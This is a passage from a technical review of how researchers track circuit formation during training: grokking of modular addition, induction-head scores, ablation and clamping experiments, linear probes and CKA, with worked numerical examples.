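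The two measures rely on separating key frequencies from the rest, so they do not carry over unchanged to networks that use every frequency. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number.

### Measures that need only the current checkpoint

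Three studies from 2026 track the same algorithm in small MLPs without a list of frequencies from the finished network.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measure how far each neuron concentrates on one frequency. Their score is the sum of the fourth powers of the neuron's wave strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one wave has all the strength and 1/*n* if *n* waves share it equally. They tracked it on addition modulo 23, training on 75% of the pairs.

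One paper describes grokking as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. During memorisation, several frequencies grow at different speeds within each neuron. In the first generalisation stage, each neuron's leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

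In the network of He and colleagues, the test loss fell during the first generalisation stage while the weights were still growing, whereas on addition modulo 113 the test loss stayed flat and the weights shrank while the circuit formed. The long period of hidden progress may therefore not be a general feature of grokking. But the two networks differ in architecture, modulus and share of pairs used for training, any of which could explain the difference. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues, for example, generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

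He and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network with small starting weights, that those weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. A frequency has an advantage if it starts out strong and its waves in the input and output weights are already nearly aligned. In principle, researchers could therefore predict the frequencies before training begins. However, the proof covers individual neurons in a two-layer network, not the transformer with its five shared frequencies.

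Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, argues that much of the algorithm is already present when the network finishes memorising. Swaroop trained an MLP with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. The neurons' input weights followed near-perfect square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth sine waves. Swaroop measured the strongest frequency and the position of each neuron's waves, replaced the neuron's weights with ideal waves that matched, and tested the rebuilt network.

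Networks rebuilt from checkpoints at the end of memorisation already reached substantial accuracy, while the real networks were still close to zero. The effect was most striking in networks that Swaroop had trained with some deliberately wrong labels. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs at the end of training.

| Wrong labels in the training data | Real network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
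| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

Swaroop concludes that the network largely encodes the algorithm while memorising, and that grokking then sharpens it. If so, circuit formation starts during the phase that Nanda and colleagues call memorisation, when their restricted loss was still high. But the rebuilding procedure is an easier test to pass than restricted loss. It removes every irregularity from the weights and gives weak and strong neurons the same influence, so it can succeed even when the network's own signal is still too weak to have much effect.

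The last row also shows that an alarm based on the rebuilt network's accuracy can be false. Networks trained with 30% wrong labels never generalised, yet their rebuilt versions scored 95.8%.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly its first-layer neurons contribute. They estimated each neuron's contribution from the size of its outgoing weights. Their participation score equals 1 if all 256 neurons contribute equally and falls towards zero if a few dominate. The score was 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training data. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it hardly changed afterwards. Across five seeds, the circuit therefore became concentrated in fewer neurons during the grokking delay.

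This measure requires neither test data nor any knowledge of the algorithm, but its usefulness depends on the training method. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with gradients rescaled so that every first-layer neuron received a signal of the same size. These networks learned the same rotation algorithm and reached 97.6% test accuracy, but their participation score ended at 0.99. Networks can therefore generalise without concentrating the circuit in fewer neurons, and a monitor that relied on a falling score could miss them.

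### Addition as part of a larger circuit

Progress measures can also show the order in which a network learns the parts of a more complex skill. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. Here the network must look up the value of b, which is 17, and add 19 to get 36. In the trained network, the last MLP adds by rotation, and a modified induction circuit looks up the variables. A first-layer head copies each variable's name to the position of the number that follows it, and the second layer uses the name to find the right number.

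Exoo and colleagues built separate measures for these parts. To test addition, they bypassed the lookup, gave the MLP the two numbers directly and counted how many of the 3,481 possible pairs it added correctly. This test doesn't require a list of frequencies. To test the lookup, they checked whether each head attended to the right position and whether each variable's name matched itself better than it matched the other names.

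The network learned addition first, within about 5,000 steps, and could then solve problems that contained only numbers. Some lookup measures had begun to rise by then. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on problems with variables jumped, just as the first layer began to attend to the variables in the question and the name matching became precise.

The training data never included problems with b as the second number to be added, and the network still failed on these until after step 14,500. An accuracy curve would show this failure but not its cause. The circuit measures showed that the addition circuit already worked and that the lookup was at fault. The first layer attended less to b than to other variables, so the second layer failed to find b's number. As attention to b strengthened between steps 14,500 and 16,000, accuracy on these problems caught up with the rest. A second training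 run showed the same two jumps at different times, and its late weakness affected a different variable.

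## Scores and interventions that follow the induction circuit

The heads of the induction circuit do the same jobs in every model that forms it, whereas the key frequencies of an addition network change from seed to seed. This makes the induction circuit easier to follow during training. A circuit score measures how strongly a head, or a pair of heads, does one of these jobs. Researchers can compute it for every head at any checkpoint, without training a classifier or waiting for the run to end.

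### Where a head attends

The previous-token score is the average attention weight that a head gives to the token immediately before the current one. Olsson and colleagues compute it on ordinary text. A head that always attends one token back scores 1.

The prefix-matching score measures the first half of the random-sequence test that defines induction heads. It is the average attention weight that a head gives, during the repetition, to the token that followed the current token's previous appearance. Olsson and colleagues show the model a block of 25 tokens four times. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat 50 tokens once and average over 1,000 sequences.

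In a shorter invented sequence, K M P T K M P T, the weights at the first four positions don't count because nothing has repeated yet.

| Position | Token | Position that should get the attention | Weight from an example induction head | Weight from a head with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | 2 (M) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 6 | M | 3 (P) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 7 | P | 4 (T) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 8 | T | 5 (K) | 0.80 | 0.13 |
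| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A head with no preference spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones, so at position 5 it gives each of them one fifth. In the version with 50 tokens, such a head would score about 0.014, the average of 1/51, 1/52 and so on up to 1/100. A score of 0.5 in that version is about 36 times as high. A perfect previous-token head scores 0, and so does a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it.

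### What a head writes

Besides attending to the right token, an induction head must make that token more likely, and the copying score measures whether it does. Olsson and colleagues take the head's output on random tokens, convert it directly into logits, keep only the logits that the head raises above the average, and compute what share of the increase goes to the attended token. They rescale this share to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's.

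A head can do well on one score and badly on the other. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These don't count as induction heads. In their model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On a sentence given in English, French and German, this head attended to the word, in the earlier language, whose translation should come next. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output further. The copying score leaves out any effect that goes through later layers, so it can underrate such a head.

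In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how fully these simple descriptions account for what real heads do. In small two-layer models, Scherlis replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost by removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but a test for exact matches would miss a fair amount of what an induction head does.

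### Whether two heads are connected

A model could contain a strong previous-token head and a strong induction head that have nothing to do with each other. The composition score measures how much a later head reads from the directions in which an earlier head writes. For the induction circuit, the relevant kind is K-composition, in which the earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys:

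K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_OV is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and W_QK is the matrix the later head uses to compare queries and keys. The bars denote the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head uses none of what the earlier head writes. It depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no test text.

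*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), another version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, tracked this score as their two-layer language model trained. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads became induction heads. The previous-token heads connected with the induction heads during two of the middle stages of training, and the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell later.

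The composition score depends on how strongly a head writes in each direction, and Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that this can hide real connections. Suppose an earlier head writes in one direction with strength 10 and in another with strength 1. If a later head reads the strong direction and an unrelated one equally, the composition score is 0.70. If it reads the weak direction and an unrelated one equally, the score is 0.07, although the two heads share exactly one direction in both cases. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a measure that counts shared directions and ignores strength.

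They compared both measures on a trained two-layer model with two previous-token heads. Their measure clearly linked both heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score linked only one of them and gave relatively high values to many unrelated pairs of heads. It also changed substantially when they applied a standard simplification to a model's weights. This matters for tracking because weights change size throughout training, so the score could drift even if the same heads stay connected.

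An induction head can also work without a previous-token head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version in which a first-layer head attends to the earlier copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to attend to the position after it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this mechanism in GPT-2. The prefix-matching score would still detect such a head, but a researcher tracking only previous-token scores and K-composition could miss the circuit.

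### Why scores that rise together are not enough

More than 75% of the final in-context learning forms while prefix-matching scores rise, but this timing does not show that induction heads produce all of it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might be learning to combine layers in general during this period. If so, the prefix-matching score would closely follow in-context learning even if other two-layer circuits produced most of it.

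To find out whether the circuit causes the ability, researchers have to change the circuit and see whether the ability changes too. More checkpoints would not settle the question, because even if one score rises slightly before another, a common cause could have produced both rises.

### Letting one layer form the circuit

A first-layer head normally cannot find "the position after an A", because the key at each position reflects only the token there. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with a small change to the architecture that they call a smeared key. Each head can mix the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

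new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Training sets *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In the sequence A B C A, a head with *s* near 0 has a key at position 2 that reflects the A before it. At position 4, the head can therefore match the current A to that key, attend to position 2 and copy B without relying on an earlier layer.

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump, and a two-layer model with them might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared them with ordinary models trained the same way. The one-layer model with smeared keys showed the jump, while the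 ordinary one never did. The two-layer model with smeared keys showed it earlier than the ordinary one.

This is much better evidence than matching curves because the experimenters changed the timing themselves. But they trained each model only once, and smeared keys could also help with other computations that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but allow that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

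### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from small models and measured the effect on in-context learning. They did this more than 50,000 times, at checkpoints throughout training, and tested the altered model on 10,000 passages each time. Each removal took two passes through the model.

1. They ran the intact model and saved the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran it again with one head's output set to zero, and forced all the other heads to use the saved patterns.

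The second step stops the damage from spreading through later attention patterns. It also makes the test understate the importance of previous-token heads, whose main role is to determine where induction heads attend.

In small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. The score is the difference between losses early and late in a passage, so it can improve when a model gets worse. If removing heads damages ordinary prediction, the model can partly compensate late in the passage, where it has more earlier text to use.

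The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP may combine the outputs of several heads. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They did not remove heads from their large models, where the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

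Removing one head at a time can also mislead when several heads do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The model had to answer with the matching label, here 0. Labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help.

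The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%. Several second-layer heads had become induction heads by then.

| Second-layer heads left in the finished model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except the strongest | about 98% |
| Only the strongest | about 98% |

The seven weaker heads together could solve the task almost as well as the strongest head alone, but removing any one of them had almost no effect. A researcher who tried only single removals might therefore conclude that they were irrelevant. When Singh and colleagues trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head, it learned the task whichever of the eight they kept, though the transition came later.

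### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Removing heads from saved checkpoints shows what a circuit does at that point in training, but not what delayed its formation. Singh and colleagues therefore intervened during training by "clamping" one part of the circuit, which means fixing it at its ideal behaviour from the first step, and let training develop the rest. If the plateau in the loss disappears, the slow formation of the clamped part was causing it.

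For these experiments they kept only the strongest second-layer head, and the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. They divided the circuit into three parts.

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- Matching lets the induction head compare the current token with what the first layer has copied.
- Copying carries the label from the attended position to the output.

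| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Only the attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same shape |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
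| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start, and it nearly did so when only matching was left. The plateau returned when two or more parts had to develop together. None of these runs left only the first layer to learn, so the evidence that this layer is a single part learned smoothly is less direct.

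A toy model from the same paper shows why parts that learn smoothly can produce a jump together. The network's output is the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is 1. With squared error, each training step changes *a* in proportion to *bc*(1 − *abc*). This expression is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1 and about 0.22 when all three are 0.5. Learning is therefore slow while all three are small and speeds up as they grow, because each number increases the changes to the others. If *b* and *c* are already 1, the expression is 0.9 even when *a* is only 0.1, and it shrinks steadily as *a* approaches 1, so there is no plateau.

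The clamping runs also explain why the transition came later when Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters or the number of labels. With more characters, only matching took longer to learn, and with more labels, only copying took much longer. The full loss curve alone could not have distinguished these causes.

Singh and colleagues then tried to get the same information from a normal run. At each checkpoint they substituted an ideal version of one part and computed the loss, much as Nanda and colleagues did when they kept or deleted frequencies. The resulting curves correctly showed that copying develops sooner than the rest of the circuit. But all of the curves dropped suddenly, including the one for copying, because the other parts delayed copying in a normal run. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that progress measures are correlational, even when each point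 comes from an intervention.

To use clamping, researchers must already know the circuit well enough to specify its ideal behaviour, and a clamped run differs from the one they want to understand. Clamping can help explain a transition, but it can't warn researchers that one is coming in a new model. Making previous-token attention perfect from the first step left the transition almost unchanged, so a high previous-token score does not by itself show that induction is about to appear.

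### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem enough to prove when each part of the circuit forms. Their task resembles that of Singh and colleagues. The model sees *N* pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must produce its label. The network has two layers with one attention head each, followed by an output layer. Each layer's output is concatenated with its input instead of added to it, which keeps the different kinds of information separate.

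The network has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of an item's vector, so it has 114,688 weights when *D* = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all of them throughout training, whatever the value of *D*. The proof relies on symmetry. If the items are random vectors with no favoured direction, rotating all of them leaves the task unchanged, so training affects every direction in the same way. Each block of weights therefore keeps a simple fixed pattern, and training changes only the pattern's strength. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the whole data distribution, but networks trained on random samples also ended up with the predicted structure.

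In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head.

| Number | What it controls | Time to form with *N* pairs |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The output layer passes on the label that the second layer has retrieved | Proportional to *N* |
| β | The second layer attends to the label whose item matches the final one | Proportional to *N*² |
| α | The first layer makes each label attend to the item before it | Proportional to *N*² |

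When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. They then proved that the remaining three always form in the order γ, β, α. This second proof also assumes, among other things, that only these three numbers can change and that the final item always comes from the last pair.

The order follows from how useful each part is while the others are untrained. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the sequence. The right label makes up roughly 1/*N* of that average, so the output layer can reduce the loss a little by passing the average on. Once it does, better attention in the second layer starts to help. The untrained first layer already provides a weak signal, also of size 1/*N*, because its average at each label includes the item just before. The two weak signals multiply, so β grows at a rate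 of about 1/*N*². After β and γ have formed, precise attention in the first layer helps a lot, so α rises quickly.

This adds a quantitative account of the plateau to the clamping results. Three numbers are enough to produce a sudden change, without any hidden store of complicated structure, because each depends on the others for its learning signal and the last one forms quickly. For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau about four times as long.

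The three numbers correspond well to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found, although the two studies trained different networks. In the minimal model, however, attention to the previous item forms last, so a previous-token score would be of little use for forecasting there. Ordinary text may well be different, since knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without an induction head.

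### Which heads carry few-shot learning

The interventions so far concern either copying a label from the sequence or the drop in loss between token 50 and token 500. But people often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads are responsible for that ability in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

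A prompt might contain ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by "big:". The model should answer "small". Yin and Steinhardt chose prompts that did not contain the answer, so the model could not produce it by literal copying.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correctly answered examples. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the recorded output. A head gets a high function-vector score if inserting its output makes the model favour the right answer again.

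Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some function-vector heads, which encode the task.

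To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, researchers removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Benefit of later over earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same effect as removing random heads | In models above 345 million parameters, the larger loss of the two |
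| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Large drop, especially in larger models | In the same models, the smaller loss of the two |

The effects of removing heads depended on model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The gap between their effects on the loss-based measure narrowed as models grew, and in models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind affected that measure little more than removing random heads. This last result differs from Olsson and colleagues' finding in small attention-only models, but Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLPs, and the two studies removed heads in different ways.

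The main disagreement is therefore largely about which ability to measure. Olsson and colleagues explicitly chose the loss-based definition. Their correlational results for large models do not establish that induction heads are responsible for few-shot learning in those models, and Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments are good evidence that the heads mostly aren't.

Induction heads could still matter for how few-shot learning develops. Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction scores, function-vector scores and few-shot accuracy during the training of seven Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction scores, then kept improving gradually. These timings are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints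 per model.

Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the more complex function-vector mechanism develop. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, so their attention no longer fits the induction test as well. Removing induction heads during training, rather than afterwards, would help decide between these explanations, but they did not run that experiment.

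The prefix-matching score is a good indicator of whether a model can continue a repeated sequence, but a poor measure of few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, the score rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly while few-shot accuracy continued to grow. A researcher relying on the score would have detected the start of few-shot learning but missed most of the later improvement. A falling score in one head would be just as easy to misread, because the head may be shifting to a function that matters more for few-shot learning.

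## Linear probes and representational similarity

Researchers can compute circuit scores for induction heads because they already know what those heads do. Linear probes and centered kernel alignment (CKA) require less knowledge of the mechanism. A probe tests for one chosen piece of information, while CKA compares all of a layer's activations at two checkpoints. Researchers have used probes and related geometric measures to study grokking, but nobody appears to have used probes or CKA over the period when induction heads form.

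### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know when the activations of a grokking network begin to contain the answers to unfamiliar addition questions.

1. Take one checkpoint and freeze its weights.
2. Run the questions through the network and record the activations at one layer, for example the final vector at the equals sign.
3. Train a new linear classifier to predict the answers from these activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.
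4. Test the classifier on questions that it did not train on.
5. Repeat with a fresh classifier at the next checkpoint.

The classifier is linear so that it can do little computation of its own. A more powerful one might learn to add modulo 113 itself when the activations contain the two numbers but not their sum.

To date a transition with a probe, researchers also need a rule for when the probe has succeeded. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives one for probes of 35 word categories in the output weights of the language model Pythia-160M. The onset is the first checkpoint where accuracy is at least 55% and at least five percentage points above its level before training, provided that accuracy still meets both thresholds at the next two checkpoints. For 19 of the categories, the onset was step 256. The next two checkpoints were at steps 512 and 1,000, so someone monitoring the run could not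 have confirmed these onsets before step 1,000.

Some papers use "probe" for measures that involve no trained classifier. The "induction probe" in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores a head's own attention and output. Singh and colleagues also used no trained classifier when they measured "induction strength" as a head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. These are circuit scores, which measure what a head does, while a trained probe measures what a classifier can extract, whether or not the network extracts it too.

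### What a probe's accuracy can mean

A probe can be accurate for reasons other than what the network has learned. One control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still does well, its accuracy comes from the probing procedure. Another control is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture, because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input.

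*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows why the second control, probing an untrained model, matters. Researchers injected an artificial signal into a language model's activations and trained a probe to find its location. Before the model had received any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. A researcher who ran only the shuffled-label control on a later checkpoint could have concluded that training had produced information that was there from the start. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by training the same kind of readout on an untrained model as a baseline.

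A probe's accuracy can also get so close to 100% early in training that it can't distinguish later checkpoints. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports results from probes for 164 distinctions at many checkpoints of a language model. Median accuracy was 65.3% in the untrained model, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and 99.9% at the end. The probes' median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8, so it would not have worked as a simple measure of progress either.

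Even when controls rule out other explanations for a probe's accuracy, the network may not use the information the probe detects. In the introspection study, a probe located the injected signal with 98.3% accuracy after 8.4 billion training tokens, while the model's answers were correct 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. In hindsight, the probe's result looks like an early sign of this ability, but its accuracy alone could not have shown whether the model would learn to report the location.

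Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses some information, as with the ablations of the addition circuit. A less direct approach is to check whether the information lies in parts of the activations that affect the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) does this for binding, meaning which items a prompt has associated with each other. It compares a probe on the whole activation vector with one restricted to directions that influence the correct answer's score. In five Pythia models, the unrestricted probe increasingly outperformed the restricted one as training went on. This is consistent with a growing amount of readable information that has little effect on the output, but the restriction could also have made the probe less accurate.

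### A slow representation and a fast readout

Probes can help to explain the plateau before grokking because they separate two possible causes of poor test accuracy. The internal layers may not yet represent the questions in a useful way, or they may do so while the last layer fails to take advantage of it. Chou and colleagues therefore divide the network into two parts:

*f*(*x*) = *W* φ(*x*)

Here φ(*x*) is the representation, the final vector of activations for input *x*, and *W* is the readout, the matrix that turns this vector into logits. The researchers keep φ fixed, train a new readout (the probe) on the network's own training examples, and compare its test accuracy with the network's. They use strong weight decay to stop the probe from memorising the training examples. If the probe does much better on test examples than the original readout, the network's poor test accuracy is due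 to the original readout.

They trained an MLP and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown positions in a list of 40. Their evidence for early progress on these tasks comes from another measure, the critical dimension. They do not report when probe accuracy began to rise, so the results do not show whether a probe would have succeeded before test accuracy improved.

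The critical dimension is roughly the number of random directions we must project the activations onto for a linear boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate. The critical dimension can reveal differences that a probe misses, because a probe's accuracy reflects only the single best boundary. Suppose two classes have their centres at −2 and 2 on one axis, with a spread of 1 around each centre. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however widely both classes spread along a second axis. If we project the points onto a diagonal line instead, accuracy is still 97.7% when the second spread is 0.1 but falls to about 58% when it is 10. A readout trained on limited data may not find the best direction, so the smaller spread is more useful in practice.

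In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose. Roughly 5–50% of its total drop, measured on test examples, came before that point. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout training instead of changing suddenly at grokking. The percentages can be calculated only after the run ends, when the total drop is known. The timing of the rise is also retrospective, because they define it as the moment when test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum (or 60% accuracy for parity). The evidence from parity is weaker because the transformer grokked in only one of three seeds.

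The readout analysis compared the activations with the correct labels, using a score that is high when questions with the same answer have similar activations. Under idealised conditions, the unnormalised score is proportional to how quickly a new readout, starting from zero, would initially reduce its loss. During the plateau, the score was much higher on training examples than on test examples. This difference shrank as the networks grokked, and it was substantially smaller in comparison runs with settings that prevented grokking. These results support an account in which the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the representation catches up.

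Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, used the same division to study what happens when a network loses an ability after grokking. Jia transferred weights from networks that could compute *a* + *b* modulo 113 to the task 2*a* + *b*, then kept training after the new networks had generalised. In two-layer networks, accuracy fell from about 98% to a low of 19%. A new readout trained on the frozen activations recovered only 50%, so the internal layers had deteriorated. In one-layer networks, a new readout reached 91%, so most of the useful information was still available.

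### Probes on handwritten digits

The clearest probe results on delayed generalisation come from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and they give little support for using probes as an early warning. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained a 12-layer MLP, fitted probes to every internal layer using the training images, and tested the probes on other images. Probe accuracy rose across all layers together with the network's test accuracy, not before it.

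In the same network, the rank of the activations (roughly the number of independent directions they use) fell as test accuracy rose. With 7,000 training images, test accuracy improved in two stages, and the rank fell, rose and fell again. The total size of the weights declined smoothly and hardly differed between networks that generalised in different ways. Fan and colleagues therefore propose rank as a better indicator of generalisation than weight size, although in these runs the rank changed at about the same time as test accuracy.

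Chou and colleagues found that probe accuracy on MNIST can fall before test accuracy rises. They probed the last hidden layer of a three-layer MLP trained on 1,000 images, with starting weights six times their usual size. The critical dimension increased as probe accuracy fell, so training was making the representation worse. Test accuracy ended at around 80%, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

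They conclude that this example is an artefact of an unusual training setup. The earlier probe results may have the same problem, because Fan and colleagues also produced the delay with large starting weights and a small training set. Neither experiment shows what a probe would do in a network that groks modular addition.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* trained a transformer to compute angles between cities without ever giving it their coordinates. A linear probe could read the coordinates slightly before the angles became accurate. The representation then settled within the first 15% or so of training, while the loss continued to fall and accuracy continued to rise. This was an ordinary plateau in learning, not grokking, but it is the pattern one would expect if a representation forms before the rest of the network can fully use it. The researchers knew which hidden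 variables to look for, which matters because a probe can track only attributes that someone has thought to label.

### How CKA compares two checkpoints

CKA requires no labels. Researchers run the same inputs through two checkpoints and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They subtract each column's average and compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

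*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), among other studies, uses this linear version. The bars again denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀX records how the neurons at one checkpoint vary together, and YᵀX records how neurons at one checkpoint vary with neurons at the other. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall size.

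This score can fail to reflect that a new neuron has started to respond. In a small example, only neuron 1 responds to the four inputs at the earlier checkpoint. At the later checkpoint, neuron 2 also responds, with a tenth of neuron 1's variance.

| Input | Neuron 1, earlier | Neuron 2, earlier | Neuron 1, later | Neuron 2, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.316 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.316 |
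| R | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.316 |
| S | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.316 |

The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 4, so the numerator is 16. The size of XᵀX is 4. YᵀY has diagonal entries 4 and 0.4, so its size is √(16 + 0.16), or about 4.02. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 4.02), or about 0.995.

By this measure the network has barely changed, even though a linear classifier can distinguish P from Q perfectly at the later checkpoint and no classifier could at the earlier one. If the new direction has *r* times the variance of the old one, CKA is 1/√(1 + *r*²), which falls to 0.89 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.71 when *r* is 1. A new circuit could therefore go unnoticed while it accounts for a small share of the activity, even if it already carries important information.

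CKA can also stay the same when a change matters a great deal. Suppose that the two neurons at the later checkpoint swap roles. This is a kind of rotation, so CKA between the activations before and after the swap is exactly 1. But a readout that used the sign of neuron 1 to separate P and Q from R and S would now get only two of the four inputs right. A probe kept from the earlier checkpoint would fail in the same way, but a newly trained probe would adapt to the swap.

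Ignoring rotations helps when researchers compare separately trained networks, which may perform the same computation with different neurons, as *Unraveling Syntax* points out. But it can hide the change researchers want to detect when they compare checkpoints of one network.

A high similarity score does not show which features two checkpoints share. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) therefore decomposes an image model's activations into many features and follows each one across layers and checkpoints.

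### Similarity maps of training

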